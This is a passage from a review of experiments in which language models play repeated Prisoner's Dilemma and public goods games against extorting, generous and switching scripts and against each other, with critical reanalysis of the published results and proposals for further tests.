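| Outcome of the round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from its current move | (X − 1) − 3(Y − 1) |
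|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 11/13 | −2/13 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperates | 1/2 | −1/2 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperates | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column gives the extorter's chance of cooperating next minus its current move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the change is 11/13 − 1 = −2/13. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The last column is always 26 times the change, so it must average zero too, which gives X − 1 = 3(Y − 1) on average. The partner can't change this relation by playing differently, because the argument doesn't depend on what the partner does.

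Suppose the partner always cooperates, and let x be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. In the long run,

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x),

which gives x = 7/11. The partner earns 3 points in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 21/11, or 1.91. The extorter earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or 3.73. Its gain over mutual defection is 2.73, three times the partner's gain of 0.91.

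If the partner always defects, the game soon settles into mutual defection, and both players get 1 point a round. That is 0.91 points less for the partner and 2.73 less for the extorter than if the partner had given in. Tit for Tat does no better than constant defection in the long run, because sooner or later both players defect in the same round and neither cooperates again. Press and Dyson conclude that a partner that adjusts its play only to raise its own score does best to give in.

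The relation holds exactly only in an infinitely long game, the setting in which *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes these strategies. In a game of N rounds, the expected average of the last column can differ from zero by up to 26/N, or 1.3 points a round in a 20-round game, so scores in short games may not fit the formula closely.

A generous strategy uses the same mathematics but takes the 3-point payoff for mutual cooperation as its baseline. With a factor of three, the averages satisfy 3 − X = 3(3 − Y), where X is now the generous player's score. If the partner sometimes defects, both players average less than 3 points, and the generous player's shortfall is three times the partner's. The partner never averages less than the generous player, and in a long game can do no better than to cooperate every time.

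Always cooperating therefore scores the most points in the long run against either strategy. Together they make a useful test because a player that knew the scripts and wanted only points would cooperate with both, while a player that cared about fair treatment might refuse to cooperate with the extorter.

### Newer models against the two strategies

De Melo and colleagues used this pair of strategies in their main experiment. Each model played the investment game for 20 rounds against a script that the prompt described as a "participant from an online pool". They varied three things about this supposed person:

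- its reputation, which was cooperative, competitive or unknown, and supposedly came from a questionnaire
- its strategy, extortion or generosity
- its facial expressions, which the model saw as a picture without a caption after each round.

The opponent's cooperative face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after the opponent exploited the model. The competitive face swapped these two expressions. Both faces showed anger when the model exploited the opponent. A third face stayed neutral throughout. *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (De Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021) had already tested this combination of reputation, strategy and expression on 711 people.

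The three factors make 18 conditions. Each of the older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) played 39 games per condition, or 702 games per model. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played ten games per condition, or 180 per model.

#### What each reply was worth

The payoffs in this experiment, 7, 5, 3 and 2, are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 2 points added to each. Adding a constant does not change how much one move gains over another, so the results are comparable with those from games with the usual payoffs.

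*The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) used the same payoffs with people and published the scripts' probabilities of cooperating. The calculations below assume that the 2026 experiment used the same scripts.

| Outcome of the previous round | Extorting script | Generous script |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 0% | 100% |
| Both cooperated | 69.2% | 100% |
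| Only the script cooperated | 0% | 18.2% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 53.8% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36.4% |

Both scripts enforce a factor of three, like the examples above. The next table gives each player's expected points over 20 rounds, with the model's first.

| Model's play | Against extortion | Against generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 76 and 116 | 100 and 100 |
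| Cooperate, but defect in round 20 | 78 and 113 | 102 and 97 |
| Tit for Tat | 62 and 67 | 100 and 100 |
| Always defect | 60 and 60 | 87 and 53 |

Cooperating in every round but the last scores highest in both columns. Defecting throughout scores 18 points lower against the extorter and 15 lower against the generous script, so a self-interested model that knows its opponent's rule has no reason to defect against either script before the last round.

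#### What the models did

On average, the three newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous opponents and 17.7% of the time with extorters. Their overall cooperation rates were similar, ranging from 52.3% for Gemini 3 to 56.7% for Claude 4.6.

For the older models, de Melo and colleagues report rates of 74.4% with generous opponents and 33.4% with extorters, from an analysis that also included human players. The second number is doubtful because it is identical to the one they give for opponents with a negative reputation and does not fit their other averages. If those averages weight every condition equally, the rate with extorters must be between about 20% and 26%. The older and newer models therefore probably differ less in how they treat extorters than the published numbers suggest.

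The newer models lost points by refusing to cooperate with extorters. The extorting script cooperates only after rounds in which the model cooperated, and then at most 69.2% of the time. A model that cooperated in 17.7% of rounds could therefore expect at most about 66 points, at least 10 fewer than it would have earned by always cooperating.

These models probably did not misread the payoffs, since they played the harmony game perfectly. But nobody told them the script's rule, so they may not have known that cooperating would raise their score. The extorter opens with a defection. A model that answers with Tit for Tat will usually reach mutual defection within a few rounds, and the script never cooperates after that. From then on, the record looks like a game against Always Defect, and the model can discover its mistake only by cooperating again despite repeated defection.

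The models' explanations suggest that they misjudged the opponent in this way. In a sample from the second round against an extorter, Claude 4.6 wrote that defecting would show it did not tolerate exploitation and give the opponent an incentive to cooperate. That reasoning suits Tit for Tat but not this script, which always defects after the model has defected. De Melo and colleagues caution that such explanations may be rationalisations after the fact.

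The models may also have been unwilling to accept an unequal deal, as people often are. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, found that people refused to cooperate fully with an extorter, even though this reduced their own earnings. It reduced the extorter's earnings even more, so extortion earned less than generosity. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity in long games where people knew they were playing a computer.

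This points to two further experiments. In one, the prompt would state the extorter's probabilities. A model that refused to cooperate because it misunderstood the script should start to cooperate, while one that refused because the split was unequal should go on refusing. In the other, the prompt would state that the opponent is a fixed program. A model that defects to reform its opponent should then stop, because a fixed program can't learn.

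De Melo and colleagues also fitted simple strategies to the models' play. When the opponent's reputation was good or unknown, all three newer models were closest to Tit for Tat against extorters, and almost always closest to Always Cooperate against generous opponents. Tit for Tat alone could account for most of the play in both cases, because the generous script never defects against a partner that keeps cooperating. The different fits therefore don't show that the models switched strategies.

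Against the extorting script, the models cooperated in 17.7% of rounds, whereas Tit for Tat cooperates in about 11%, so Tit for Tat does not fully explain their behaviour. The models must sometimes have cooperated when Tit for Tat would have defected, but not often enough to benefit much from it.

#### Reputation and facial expressions

The newer models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with opponents that had a good reputation and in 41.5% with those that had a bad one. The reputation did not predict how the script would play, but the models had some reason to rely on it because the prompt presented it as information about a real person.

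De Melo and colleagues compared the three factors using partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in cooperation that a factor accounts for after the effects of the other factors are removed.

| Model | Strategy | Reputation | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
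| Gemini 3 | 0.86 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Strategy mattered most for every model, though reputation mattered almost as much for GPT-4o. Of the older models, GPT-4o was the least successful at overcoming a bad first impression when the opponent turned out to be generous. Among the newer models, expression detectably affected only Gemini 3's cooperation rate, and the effect was small (p = 0.039).

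De Melo and colleagues go a little too far in treating these values as the weights that each model gives to the three kinds of information. Partial eta squared also depends on how much a model's play varies between games in the same condition, so a very consistent model can have a high value for a factor that changes its cooperation rate only slightly. The differences in cooperation rates would be easier to interpret.

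Before each round, de Melo and colleagues asked the newer models how likely the opponent was to cooperate, and the opponent's facial expressions clearly affected the answers. The models seem to have noticed the expressions but given them little weight once they had better evidence from the opponent's moves. The question itself may have influenced play, since asking GPT-4 for a prediction slightly increased mutual cooperation in the experiment by Akata and colleagues. Only the newer models had to give explanations in their main games, which could also account for some of the difference between the generations.

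Six open models played five games per condition. Most cooperated more with generous opponents than with extorters, but for Llama 4 the difference was small and sometimes reversed. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 hardly cooperated with opponents that had a bad reputation, even generous ones. An untested model therefore may not respond to how its opponent actually plays.

### The last round

The models were told that the game would last 20 rounds. The opponent cannot retaliate after round 20, and a model that has cooperated with a generous opponent in every earlier round earns 2 extra points by defecting in the last one. The table shows how often the newer models cooperated with generous opponents in round 20.

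| Opponent's reputation | Claude 4.6 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Unknown | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Bad | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

De Melo and colleagues write that Gemini 3 always cooperated when the opponent's reputation was good, but their counts show four defections. Gemini 3 was the only one of the three models whose last move depended on the face. When the reputation was unknown, it cooperated in eight of ten games with a cooperative face and in two of ten with a competitive one.

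GPT-5.2 defected in the last round even when it expected its opponent to cooperate. When the opponent had a good reputation and a cooperative face, it rated the likelihood of cooperation in that round at 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, but still defected in all ten games. Defecting in the last round is the best reply, and GPT-5.2 may have found it by simple reasoning about the end of the game. Its cooperation in earlier rounds is therefore weak evidence of concern for the other player, since a self-interested player would have cooperated then too.

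Claude 4.6 could be cooperating in the last round because it follows a norm or because it fails to consider that the game is ending. The same uncertainty applies to Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed in the same way. Ninety games without a defection are strong evidence that the behaviour is consistent in these conditions. If the games are independent, they rule out a defection rate above about 3%.

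The older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, instead cooperated in 230 of 234 last rounds with generous opponents whose reputation was good or unknown, so results from one generation of models are a poor predictor of how the next will behave.

De Melo and colleagues point out that this matters when models negotiate on someone's behalf. A partner that knew it was playing Claude 4.6 could cooperate for 19 rounds, defect in the last one and gain 2 points at no risk. If it knew it was playing GPT-5.2, it would expect a defection in round 20 and have less reason to cooperate in round 19.

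An average over the whole game almost hides these differences, because one move in 20 changes the cooperation rate by only 5 percentage points.

### Opponents that change strategy

The scripts described so far each follow one rule throughout the game. An experimenter can change the rule partway through to test whether a model can revise its view of an opponent.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) first had language models play against 240 classical strategies with the usual payoffs. Some games had 50 rounds, and others had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They repeated each pairing 20 times and gave the models the full history. They report that the models did as well as the best classical strategies and were nice, retaliatory and generous.

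The study's main attraction is its range of opponents, but its results are hard to use. Singh and colleagues never name the models in the main text. They also report that the models' lead over their opponents grew steadily. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, a player leads only if it has exploited the other more often than the other has exploited it. A growing lead therefore seems to conflict with the description of the models as nice, but this may be because the study counts a player as nice if it cooperates in the first round, whatever it does later.

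In the switching experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced one classical strategy with another in mid-game. When a cooperative opponent turned to defection, the models' cooperation fell at once by about 20% and then slowly recovered. The researchers measured adaptation by the number of rounds until this recovery. But if the new opponent defects whatever the model does, each cooperative move after the switch loses the model a point. A model that has adapted should then stop cooperating for good, so a quick recovery would be a sign of poor adaptation.

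The paper also compares the models with ten people, but it contradicts itself about the results. The abstract says that the models match or surpass people in adaptability, while the list of contributions says that they are worse. In the results table, the models recover faster from a switch, taking 3.7 rounds compared with 5.4 for people. The text says that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table gives cooperation rates of 62.3% for people and 66.8% for the models.

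Another problem is that four of the five scores in that table are clearly too high for the reported cooperation rates, unless the scores and rates cover different rounds. A player that cooperates in a share c of rounds can average at most 5 − 2c points a round, and only if its opponent always cooperates. For models facing a fixed strategy, the reported cooperation rate of 81.4% allows at most 3.37 points a round, but the table gives 4.25. Until Singh and colleagues clear up these discrepancies, the study is better treated as a source of ideas for experiments than as evidence about how fast models adapt.

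A clearer measure would be the number of rounds the model takes to settle on the best reply to the new strategy, and the points it loses before then. The experimenter also has to make sure that the model can see the change. Suppose an opponent switches from Always Defect to Tit for Tat while the model is defecting in every round. Tit for Tat copies those defections, so the record looks the same as before. The model can discover the switch only by cooperating once, which loses 1 point but makes 2 extra points available in each later round. A model that never tries this may seem slow to adapt when it has had nothing to react to. Having the new script open with two rounds of cooperation would make the switch visible.

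How quickly a model seems to adapt also depends on how the prompt presents the history. If an opponent cooperates for 25 rounds and then always defects, a full record in round 36 shows 25 cooperative moves out of 35. A model that relies on the totals would still treat this opponent as cooperative, while a prompt limited to the last ten rounds would show only defections. Experimenters should therefore use the same history window for every model. They should also run games in which the opponent never changes, because a drift like Llama 2's return to cooperation with Always Defect could otherwise be mistaken for adaptation.

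## Other language models as opponents, and tournaments

When a second language model replaces a scripted opponent, the experimenter no longer controls how hostile the opponent is. Each model responds to the other, so a low cooperation rate may come from either model. The best reply is also unknown, because nobody has written down the partner's rule.

As in Axelrod's tournaments, scores also depend on who else is playing. The table gives a player's expected points from one game with the usual payoffs when every player uses either Tit for Tat or Always Defect.

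| Player and opponent | Continuation probability 0.9 | Continuation probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat against Tit for Tat | 30 | 4 |
| Tit for Tat against Always Defect | 9 | 0.33 |
| Always Defect against Tit for Tat | 14 | 5.33 |
| Always Defect against Always Defect | 10 | 1.33 |

If a share x of the opponents play Tit for Tat, the rest always defect, and the continuation probability is 0.9, Tit for Tat scores an average of 30x + 9(1 − x) points and Always Defect scores 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit for Tat does better if x is above 1/17, or about 6%. At a continuation probability of 0.25, Always Defect does better for every value of x. A model's place in a tournament therefore means little unless we know the other entrants and the expected length of the games.

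### How high scorers multiply

In a round robin, every agent plays every other agent. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, each made up of five round robins, which they called phases. Most of the tournaments had 24 agents, with two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models. A round robin among 24 agents takes 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 matches. After each phase, they added copies of the successful agents and removed copies of the unsuccessful ones.

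Their rule compares a player's average score per move, F, with the mean of the averages of all the player types, F̄. A type with N copies gets

N × (F / F̄)²

copies in the next phase, rounded to the nearest whole number. Two copies that score 1.4 times the mean become 2 × 1.96 = 3.92, which rounds to four. If the new total is above 24, the program removes agents one at a time from the lowest-scoring type that still has any. If the total is below 24, it adds copies of the highest-scoring type.

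With so few copies, rounding has a large effect. A type with two copies keeps exactly two if its score is between 87% and 112% of the mean. This probably explains why all twelve types kept two copies throughout one tournament with a 25% termination probability. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this condition an "equilibrium sweet spot", but a larger population could have shown gradual changes that rounding hid.

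### Seven tournaments with small models

In four of the tournaments, two pairs of models each played once with a 10% termination probability and once with 25%. The older pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer pair also played a tournament with a 75% termination probability and another at 10% in which the researchers put a random player back into the population in every phase. The seventh tournament had 20 agents: four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, a random player and a Bayesian program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy.

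The language models made 31,949 decisions, 12,355 of them in the seventh tournament. The newer models, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call "advanced", were small and inexpensive even at the time. The prompt gave each model the payoffs, the termination probability and up to 20 past moves, with instructions to maximise its total score and to write its reasoning before its move.

Matches were somewhat longer than the paper states. Payne and Alloui-Cros capped matches at 30 rounds, so the average should be 9.6 rounds at a termination probability of 10%, 4 at 25% and 1.33 at 75%. They report 9, 3 and 1.3. Their move counts support the higher figure at 25%, where the newer models made 1,729 moves in 460 appearances, or about 3.8 per match.

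The newer models' cooperation rates differed most when matches were shortest.

| Termination probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, the continuation probability is 0.25, well below the 0.5 needed to sustain cooperation with Grim Trigger. In this condition, Gemini almost always defected, while GPT-4o mini opened every match with cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the difference is far too large for chance to explain.

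They describe GPT-4o mini's play at 75% as "pure, unconditional cooperation", but their data contradict this. The model defected five times, always after an opponent had exploited it, and failed to retaliate only once, which was its only departure from Tit for Tat. Most matches ended after a single round, so the 95.7% mainly reflects opening moves. The results do support the claim that GPT-4o mini failed to adapt, because it opened with cooperation even though matches were unlikely to last long enough for that to benefit it.

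The number of decisions behind this result is uncertain. Payne and Alloui-Cros give 194, but five defections in 194 decisions would give a cooperation rate of 97.4%. A rate of 95.7% implies about 116 decisions, close to the 123 we would expect from the model's 92 appearances.

#### Why GPT-4o mini died out

GPT-4o mini had no copies left after the second phase, although it averaged 2.17 points per move over the tournament and Gemini averaged 2.21. The averages are close because Gemini's includes later, low-scoring phases that GPT-4o mini did not play. In the first phase, most opponents opened with cooperation, so a defector could expect about 4 points in the opening round and a cooperator about 2. By the last two phases, only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat were left. Both open with defection, so Gemini earned about 1 point a round.

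The rule for keeping the population at 24 probably eliminated GPT-4o mini. Rounding alone would have removed both its copies only if it had scored less than half the mean, which is very unlikely given its overall average. But after the second phase, Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat gained seven copies between them, so seven others had to be removed. GPT-4o mini, Tit for Tat and Generous Tit for Tat, which occasionally forgives a defection, each lost both copies, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift lost one. GPT-4o mini would have survived longer under a rule that spread the losses more evenly, though probably not indefinitely.

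With the newer models and a 10% termination probability, GPT-4o mini finished with three copies and Gemini with two, although their overall average scores were nearly equal, at 2.80 and 2.79. This was a single run, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o mini would usually finish ahead.

#### The same model in different company

The seventh tournament shows how much a model's apparent character can depend on its opponents. In the earlier tournament with a 10% termination probability, GPT-4o mini cooperated after 15.5% of the rounds in which its opponent had exploited it. In the seventh, which had the same termination probability but mostly other language models as opponents, it did so after 47.3%. The model may have become more forgiving, or it may have met more opponents whose defections followed a long run of cooperation. A conditional cooperation profile uses only the previous round, so it cannot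 distinguish between these explanations.

Claude 3 Haiku forgave even more often, 62.6% of the time, and finished with five copies to GPT-4o mini's three. Gemini and the Bayesian program finished with six each. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the companies' models have distinct "strategic fingerprints", but these come from particular small models playing particular opponents and may not apply to a company's later or larger models.

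Payne and Alloui-Cros had two language models code a 10% sample of the players' written reasoning. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of the 148 cases on which both coders agreed, compared with three of ten for GPT-4o mini. In one of its rare cooperative moves, Gemini miscalculated the expected length as four rounds and gave the long future as its reason for cooperating. This suggests that the reasoning affected the move, although one case is not strong evidence.

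### Models that write strategies

Researchers can also ask a model to write a complete strategy instead of choosing one move at a time. Willis and colleagues introduced a benchmark that does this in 2025, using ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the same procedure to four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language, and a model from the same company turned them into Python programs. The programs then played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs.

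A simulation uses the average scores to model a population of 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match, an agent draws one of the 25 strategies written for its attitude. The population changes by a Moran process, in which the simulation repeatedly picks an agent to copy, favouring those with high scores, and replaces another agent with the copy until all 12 have the same attitude. If scores made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, so an attitude that started with four of the 12 agents would take over a third of the time.

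The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the model was asked directly for strategies. In the noisy versions, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped.

| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
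| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| If scores made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Without noise, the cooperative strategies did better than the aggressive ones in this population, which Zúñiga Bolívar describes as a cooperative bias that persists across companies. This does not show that the models prefer to cooperate, because the prompt asked them to write both kinds of strategy. We would expect the same result from strategies written by any competent author, because cooperators who retaliate earn about 3 points a round from each other and hostile players earn about 1.

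The aggressive share is also more informative than the cooperative share. Without noise, cooperative and neutral strategies usually cooperated with each other and earned almost the same, so which of them took over was largely random. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, each type took over in about 49% of runs.

The label "aggressive" can be misleading. In one version of the experiment, the model criticised its own strategy and rewrote it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies then took over in 59% of the runs that started with an aggressive majority, up from 12%. They also earned 2.43 points a round against each other, up from 1.00. Two players can average 2.43 only if they cooperate in at least 47% of their moves. The rewritten strategies may have taken over more often because they cooperated more with one another.

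Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model correlates most strongly with the outcome, and cites Payne and Alloui-Cros as independent support for an aggressive Gemini. The results from the direct request give little support for this. From an equal start without noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies took over in 2% of runs, the same share as for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash did produce the highest aggressive share in the study, 77%, but only in a noisy population with an aggressive majority, after a prompt that presented the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. Changing how the researcher asked for strategies moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's result from 12% to 59%, a wider range than the 12% to 36% across the four newer models under the direct request.

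Each result comes from 500 simulated populations, all using the same 75 strategies. The apparent precision of the percentages therefore doesn't account for how much a second batch of strategies from the same model would differ. Generating several batches would be more useful than running more simulations.

### Repetition compared with reputation, mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with three other ways to give players a reason to cooperate. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen3 model. They told each model to maximise its own points and labelled the moves A0 and A1. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs T, R, P and S were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

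In the repeated game, the same two models kept playing each other, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Under *reputation*, each model met a new partner every round and saw a record of what that partner had done with others. A fuller version of the record also covered the partner's earlier partners.

A *mediator* plays on behalf of anyone who delegates the choice to it, following a plan that all players can read. Under a good plan, the mediator cooperates if everybody delegates and defects otherwise. If the other player delegates, a player then earns 2 points by also delegating but at most 1 by staying out, because the mediator defects against anyone who stays out.

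A *contract* transfers points between the players depending on their moves. For example, they could agree that anyone who defects on a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points. The defector would end up with 1 point instead of 3 and the cooperator with 2 instead of 0, so cooperation would be the better move whatever the other player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

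With these payoffs, the average score across all players equals 1 plus their average cooperation rate, so we can calculate the rates in the first column from the published scores. The second column covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other games, and shows what share of the possible gain over universal defection the models achieved.

| Arrangement | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Share of the possible gain, four games |
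|---|---|---|
| One round only | 10% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 80% |

Repetition alone raised cooperation from 10% to 77%, even though the models were explicitly told to be self-interested and were given no appeal to kindness. Their written reasoning mostly cited their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do. High cooperation in the repeated game is therefore not evidence that these models care about their partners, since nearly all of them defected when there were no future rounds.

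Reputation can in theory sustain full cooperation too, but only if models reward partners that have a good one. The models largely didn't, and they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that free-riding may look easier to get away with when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can spoil everyone's interactions.

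#### Little response to the continuation probability

Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability, which is the chance of another round. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the calculated cooperation rate was 86% at a probability of 0.7, 77% at 0.8 and 84% at 0.9. They conclude that the continuation probability has little effect on play in the repeated game, as Pal and colleagues had found.

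This doesn't show that the models ignore the future. With these payoffs, the threshold for cooperating with Grim Trigger is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and it is the same for Tit for Tat. All three probabilities are well above it, so a player that understood the theory perfectly could cooperate at all three. A proper test needs values on both sides of the threshold, such as 0.3 and 0.7. The 75% tournament run by Payne and Alloui-Cros was below the threshold, and in it one model almost stopped cooperating while the other kept cooperating.

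Tewolde and colleagues handled the length of the games better than most. Every game had 15 rounds, but the models were told only the chance of another round. The researchers then weighted each round's points by the probability that a game with a random ending would have reached that round. This gives nearly the same average as ending games at random, without some pairs getting much longer games than others by luck.

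They also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the higher-scoring models. Cooperation rose from 77% to about 98% in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but fell to zero in the one-round game. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that selection eliminated cooperators when the continuation probability was 0.25. The two results fit the calculation for Tit for Tat and Always Defect at the start of this section, where selection can favour either kind of player depending on whether the game is likely to last long enough for retaliation to matter.

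### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Li and Shirado (2025) argue in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that reasoning makes models more selfish. They had pairs of models play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Without explicit reasoning | Cooperated | With explicit reasoning | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
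| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | The same model with extended thinking | 96 |

Cooperation dropped sharply with reasoning in two of the four pairs. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 already defected almost every time without explicit reasoning, so the choice of model family matters at least as much as whether the model reasons. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in ways other than reasoning, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap between them.

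Li and Shirado therefore also varied the reasoning within one model. They used a public goods game, in which each of four players either keeps an endowment or puts it into a pool that is doubled and shared equally, so each unit contributed returns only half a unit to the contributor. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. This is better evidence that reasoning has an effect, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and the last step in the example Li and Shirado describe is to "ensure self-interest". Writing the steps may therefore have introduced a selfish goal as well as more careful thought.

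They then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o kept contributing and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o's contributions fell over the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report a similar tendency in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), another study of public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues cite both this study and Li and Shirado's as evidence that reasoning models cooperate less.

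More recent models seem to behave very differently. In de Melo and colleagues' 20-round games, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated with generous scripts 91.2% of the time. But these results conflict with Li and Shirado's only if a model's level of cooperativeness stays the same from one game to another. The studies also differ in at least four ways that could explain the difference in results.

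A self-interested player that worked out its best moves would defect in a single round, as o1 usually did, but cooperate with a generous script over 20 rounds. Most models in *CoopEval* likewise defected in one-round games and cooperated in repeated ones. Li and Shirado's game had ten rounds, but they deliberately didn't tell the models it was repeated, saying only that "future interactions are uncertain". A model that treated each round as the last would have had no strategic reason to contribute.

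Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that the horizon stated in the prompt affected how Gemini Pro played two economic games. When the prompt told it to consider only the current round, its play converged to the selfish equilibrium. It cooperated when the prompt described a ten-round game, explained how both sides could gain by cooperating, and recommended punishing exploitation. When the prompt only mentioned many rounds, its play changed slowly, in ways that depended on the opening moves, so a long horizon may not be enough on its own to produce cooperation.

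**The number of players.** In a two-player game, a player can punish a defector by defecting, but in a group, withholding a contribution also hurts those who contributed. The models in *CoopEval* had a contribution rate of 33% in a repeated three-player public goods game, compared with a cooperation rate of 77% in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Since the same models played both games, much of the difference between the public goods studies and the two-player studies may have nothing to do with reasoning.

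De Melo and colleagues' generous scripted partner kept cooperating as long as the model did, whereas o1 in an all-o1 group faced three other players that mostly kept their endowments. When Li and Shirado put o1 in groups with GPT-4o, o1's contributions rose over the ten rounds, so it could evidently respond to more cooperative partners.

Later training may have made reasoning models better at recognising when cooperation benefits them. It may also have removed much of the contrast with models that don't reason. Tewolde and colleagues report that recent models of both kinds defect in one-round games, and speculate that developers now train both on written reasoning. Their evidence about non-reasoning models is weaker than it appears, because they asked every model except the non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash to think step by step. The small Qwen model, which they also count as non-reasoning,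 and GPT-4o were therefore both reasoning in their answers. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in their one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 95% in Li and Shirado's.

Gemini 3 Flash gives the cleanest comparison because the same model played with and without reasoning. Both versions mostly defected in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, and their average scores in the repeated game were nearly identical, at 1.772 and 1.771. Similar scores don't prove that the two versions played alike, because scores also depend on the partners' moves.

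An experiment could test whether reasoning makes a model more selfish or better at maximising its score by having the model play against Tit for Tat with reasoning switched on and off, at continuation probabilities of 0.25 and 0.9. Cooperation should fall at both probabilities if reasoning makes the model more selfish whatever the payoffs, but only at 0.25 if it makes the model better at maximising its score, in which case cooperation at 0.9 should stay the same or rise. The prompt should state the continuation probability, and the experimenter should run each condition with and without an instruction to maximise points, to check whether reasoning only makes the model follow that instruction more closely.

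## Comparing a model's play with people's

A researcher needs human data from a comparable game to say that a model cooperates more than people do. People's cooperation varies widely with the payoffs, the likely length of the game and how often they have played before, so no single human rate can serve as the standard.

### How people play

Economists usually have people play games that last a random number of rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared such games with games of a fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play, in a pattern close to what theory predicts.

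In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette followed people through many repeated games. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, people cooperated less as they gained experience, until they seldom cooperated. The 2007 working paper of the same title reported that cooperation sometimes failed to rise with experience even where it could be an equilibrium. In their 2018 survey of such experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette again found that cooperation is more likely where an equilibrium can support it.

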